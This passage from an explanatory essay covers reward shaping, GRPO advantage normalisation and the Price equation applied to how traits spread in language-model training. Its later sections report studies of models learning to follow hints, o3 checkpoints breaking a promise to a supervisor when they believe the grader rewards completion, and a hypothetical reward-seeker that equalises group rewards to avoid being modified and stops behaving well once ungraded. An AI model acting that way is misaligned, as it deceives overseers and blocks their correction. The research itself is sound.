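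Müller and Kudenko's analysis also shows how to repair a constant bonus when γ is below 1. A bonus of *c* per step is the same as a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state except the last. With *c* at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, that potential is −1, and resetting it to zero at the end adds 1 to the final step. This is what 0.1 per step would have been worth if the episode had gone on forever, so an agent loses nothing by finishing early.

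Engineers often skip the formula and give a small bonus for a milestone, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that giving the bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route it learns to take. If the route without the key is worth 0.9 and the route with it 0.8, a bonus of 0.2 makes the route with the key worth more.

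Language models wrote shaping rewards for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle with a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward in response to training diagnostics. In a puzzle with a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping but only 38.2% with the language model's first attempt, although results varied widely between runs. The risk of adding an improvised reward is more worth taking when the agent would otherwise learn almost nothing.

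### The same best policy but different learning

The 1999 theorem is about the best policy, which training may never find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much this matters with an agent that has to cross a line of lava through a single opening. The agent sees only the squares around it, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. They compared no shaping, two proper potentials based on distance to the goal, and a naive bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalize retreating. Each row of the table averages ten runs.

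| Added reward | Success at the end of training | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 7.7% |

The first three rows have practically the same best policy. The unshaped agent usually failed because it never found the opening. The shortest-path potential leads through that opening, while the straight-line potential often points into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not distinguish learning speed under the straight-line potential from learning speed without shaping, but they found a clear advantage for the shortest-path potential over the straight-line one. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline in this setting and clearer when they narrowed the agent's view.

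The extra deaths occur because a distance potential jumps from a negative value to zero when the episode ends, even if it ends in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns an immediate 0.5 or so under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the added rewards total the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, an agent responds to the immediate 0.5. An agent learning in the real world would do damage long before it reached the policy that the theorem describes.

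Agents trained with the naive bonus had the fewest deaths, so they would rank best if judged by accidents alone, but they never succeeded at the task. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as finishing the task, and the trained agents walked in loops in almost every episode.

Some failures remain unexplained. On an easier puzzle with the narrower view, every unshaped run learned, but three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus this potential adds at every step, but when they reversed the bonus's sign, two of ten runs still failed.

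Even a perfect potential may not help an agent learn. Müller and Kudenko used each state's true value as its potential, so the best action always earned zero and every other action earned less. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of each action's value were zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

These are small puzzles, and training large models departs further from the theorem's assumptions. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, but in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance change during training.

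### Rewards relative to a group

Developers of language models often give one reward to a whole answer, so a level effect has to cancel in another way. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

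Suppose a group has four answers. The first two complete the task and earn a reward of 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. Only the first and third are safe. The table shows each answer's advantage under different safety bonuses.

| Answer | No bonus | 0.5 for every answer | 0.5 for safe answers | 1.5 for safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Unsafe success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
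| Safe failure | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe failure | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

A bonus for every answer raises the average reward by the same amount, so it cancels out of each answer's advantage, like the flat charge on the developer in the running example. A bonus of 0.5 for safe answers does change the training, but it only halves the advantage of the unsafe success. With a bonus of *b*, that advantage is (1 − *b*)/2, so training discourages the unsafe success only if *b* is above 1.

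At that point the safe failure starts to have a positive advantage. Refusing to answer is usually a safe failure, so a large enough bonus can teach a model to refuse. The developer could avoid this by dropping the bonus and giving an unsafe success no reward. The four rewards would then be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and only the safe success would have a positive advantage. This works well if the grader can reliably tell which successes are unsafe.

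If all four answers are safe, the bonus cancels again. That does no harm by itself, but the group then provides no training signal to keep the model's behaviour safe while the task reward favours other behaviour. If 1% of answers are unsafe, only about 4% of groups of four and about 15% of groups of sixteen contain one. The bonus also cancels if no answer is safe. A model that never asks for permission before deleting files will not learn to ask from a bonus for asking, because it never receives the bonus.

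### What changes when the spread is divided out

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − group average)/(standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward by ten now makes almost no difference, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold.

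The division has a large effect on safety bonuses when the task rewards are tied. Suppose all four answers complete the task and two of them are safe. Without the division, a bonus of 0.01 gives advantages of 0.005 and −0.005. With it, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for a bonus of 100. But in the mixed group of two successes and two failures, a bonus of 0.01 still has little effect. A small bonus therefore acts as a tie-breaker. It pushes the model strongly towards safety when safe answers earn as much task reward as unsafe ones, but only weakly when safety and task reward conflict.

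The division also limits the effect of a penalty. If four answers all succeed and one of them is dangerous, that answer has an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1,000. In a group of *G* answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size. A trivial fault and a disastrous one therefore get the same advantage when each is the only fault in its group, just as a low cap on fines removes the extra deterrent against worse conduct.

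A huge penalty can even remove most of the difference in advantage between success and harmless failure. If the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −100, the successes have an advantage of 0.59 and the harmless failure 0.56, so training pushes the model towards the failure almost as strongly as towards the successes. Without the penalty, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages of success and failure would differ by 2.

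### Fixed penalties and limits

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for an unwanted trait, so that the model trains on

task reward − λ × trait score.

They did not test this. A developer could instead set a limit on how often the trait may appear and have the training program raise λ when the measured rate is above the limit and lower it when the rate is below.

Suppose an unsafe shortcut would raise the model's expected task reward by 0.3 on nine-tenths of tasks and by 0.8 on the hardest tenth. With λ fixed at 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut on every hard task, which is 10% of all tasks. A 1% limit raises λ to 0.8, where the model gains nothing from the shortcut even on hard tasks, and the program can hold the rate at 1%. If the developer then replaces the hard tasks with harder ones, where the shortcut adds 0.95, the rate would return to 10% if λ were fixed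 at 0.8, but the limit would raise λ again.

A limit therefore suits a developer that knows what rate it can tolerate but not how much the model will gain from the shortcut. This is close to Weitzman's argument for setting quantities rather than prices. A limit has the same drawback as a minimum standard. Once the rate falls below 1%, λ drifts down to zero and the training no longer discourages the shortcut, while a fixed penalty would keep discouraging every use of it. The model will also use the shortcut in the remaining 1% of cases on the hardest tasks, where it gains the most.

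Both methods depend on how well the trait score measures what the developer cares about. If the score misses some unsafe shortcuts, training will move the model towards them, much as a bonus for benchmark scores draws engineers away from unmeasured work.

### How training changes traits that nobody rewards

A trait can also become more common when the reward has no term for it. Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes a population.

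Let P(a) be the probability of an answer *a* before a training step, and let s(a) be its score for some trait, such as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The trait's average level is E[s]. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor ω(a), which is above 1 for answers that it reinforces. The probabilities still have to sum to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The change in the trait is then

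ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if the answers that training reinforces have more of the trait than the others do. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so a trait that every answer has to the same degree cannot change in that step.

Suppose the four answers from the earlier group each start with a probability of 25%. The bonus for safe answers changes these to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, so ω is 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The first and third answers are safe, so the share of safe answers rises from 50% to 55%. The covariance gives the same increase: (1.4 + 0.8)/4 − 0.5 = 0.05.

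Now suppose there is no safety bonus, and training raises each success to 30% and lowers each failure to 20%. With one safe success and one safe failure, the share of safe answers stays at 50%. If both safe answers were successes, the share would rise to 60%, and if both were failures, it would fall to 40%. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to a Soviet experiment begun in 1959, in which Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and curled tails.

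The equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], for traits whose scores change during the step. This term is zero for traits in the text, because an answer that flatters the user is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for traits that researchers measure inside the network, because training can change how the network represents them.

Other evidence fits this view of training as selection. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each of its reasoning patterns, while each pattern's success rate stays fairly stable.

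### An experiment with hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. They ran each condition with three random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

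They then measured how much a wrong hint could sway the model. For 512 questions, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
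| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The pattern makes sense if the questions have four options, as in Soubki and colleagues' example. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right 25% of the time or less does not help. When hints are right half the time, copying earns more reward than guessing, so it becomes common before the model has learned the arithmetic.

But copying is still not the best policy. The model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, which beats copying even when 90% of the hints are right. The reward was correct, and doing the arithmetic instead of copying would have maximized it, yet five of the nine runs where at least half the hints were right learned a different policy.

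The group-relative method may have helped to keep the models copying the hint. If all eight answers to a question copy it, they are all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The task reward can end the copying only through the occasional answer that ignores the hint.

The predicted changes in hint-following, averaged over the runs in each condition, were within 0.016 of the measured ones. Because the Price equation is true by definition, the close match shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples, not that they can forecast training. They need the model from both before and after the update to calculate ω, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool.

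A second test tracked 15 features of a two-billion-parameter model's internal activity while it learned to solve word problems. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally grew and those that correlated with low reward generally shrank, but both levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of a feature's change fairly well, but not its size.

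The experiment shows that the same reward can produce opposite behaviors depending on the random seed, so a developer that checks only one run, or only the final reward, could miss the difference. Three runs per condition are too few to estimate how likely a model is to learn to follow hints.

### Models that follow the grader

Almost any reward could also reinforce a model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developer intends.

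Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. They didn't just state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

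Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could not finish its coding task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The swap matters because a model taught only that graders like a certain code style may write in that style because it has concluded that users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines the "grader gap" as the difference between the two copies when some other authority always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. The gap also grew, on average, across 14 coding evaluations with harmless style preferences, such as single or double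 quotation marks. When neither of the two competing authorities was the grader, the gap stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not merely become more responsive to authority in general.

They also checked the method on models with known habits. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

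The o3 results come from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found none. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning.

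The variety of training tasks may affect what a model learns. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 updates, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by all 1,000 updates if there is one environment, but by only ten if there are a hundred. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could be reinforced by all 1,000 in both cases, if it carries over between environments. *Physics of RL* formalises this argument in a toy model, where even a habit that is very rare at the start can become dominant if training is varied enough. If real training works the same way, a developer that adds new kinds of task to make its model more broadly capable may also make reward-seeking more likely.

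Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Reward-seeking is not inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motives that would score equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model can also earn high rewards through a collection of narrow habits, without any concept of a grader.

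Developers can try to reward good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used GRPO to reward traits such as truthfulness in GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve. Good scores after such training are encouraging, but they would look the same if the model had only learned that graders reward truthfulness. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish such a model from one that has acquired the trait.

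### How far a model in training resembles a firm

A model in training responds to differences between rewards, as a firm responds to differences between profits. But a firm can also leave the market, as the developer in the running example did when it faced a flat fee of $216 million. A model in training has no participation constraint, and subtracting 216 million from every reward in a GRPO group would not change its training. Some tasks let the agent end early, which is the closest equivalent to leaving the market, so a penalty for every step can teach it to give up.

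The larger difference is that a fine can influence only a company that has heard of it, whereas reward changes a model whether or not the model represents or pursues reward, because each update makes whatever scored well more likely. The small model that copied hints, for example, did not need to pursue reward to learn to do so. A company can also drop a precaution the day after a charge ends, but a model keeps its trained habits when nobody is scoring it, until further training changes them.

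A reward-seeker is more like a firm. Its behaviour depends on what it expects graders to reward, so it can change as soon as those expectations do, without any new reward. It may also have something like a firm's reason to avoid regulation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal from modification. Under GRPO, such a model could do this by making every answer in a group earn the same reward, which produces no update. If it concluded after release that nobody was grading it, its good behaviour might not last, just as a company might stop complying once inspections end.
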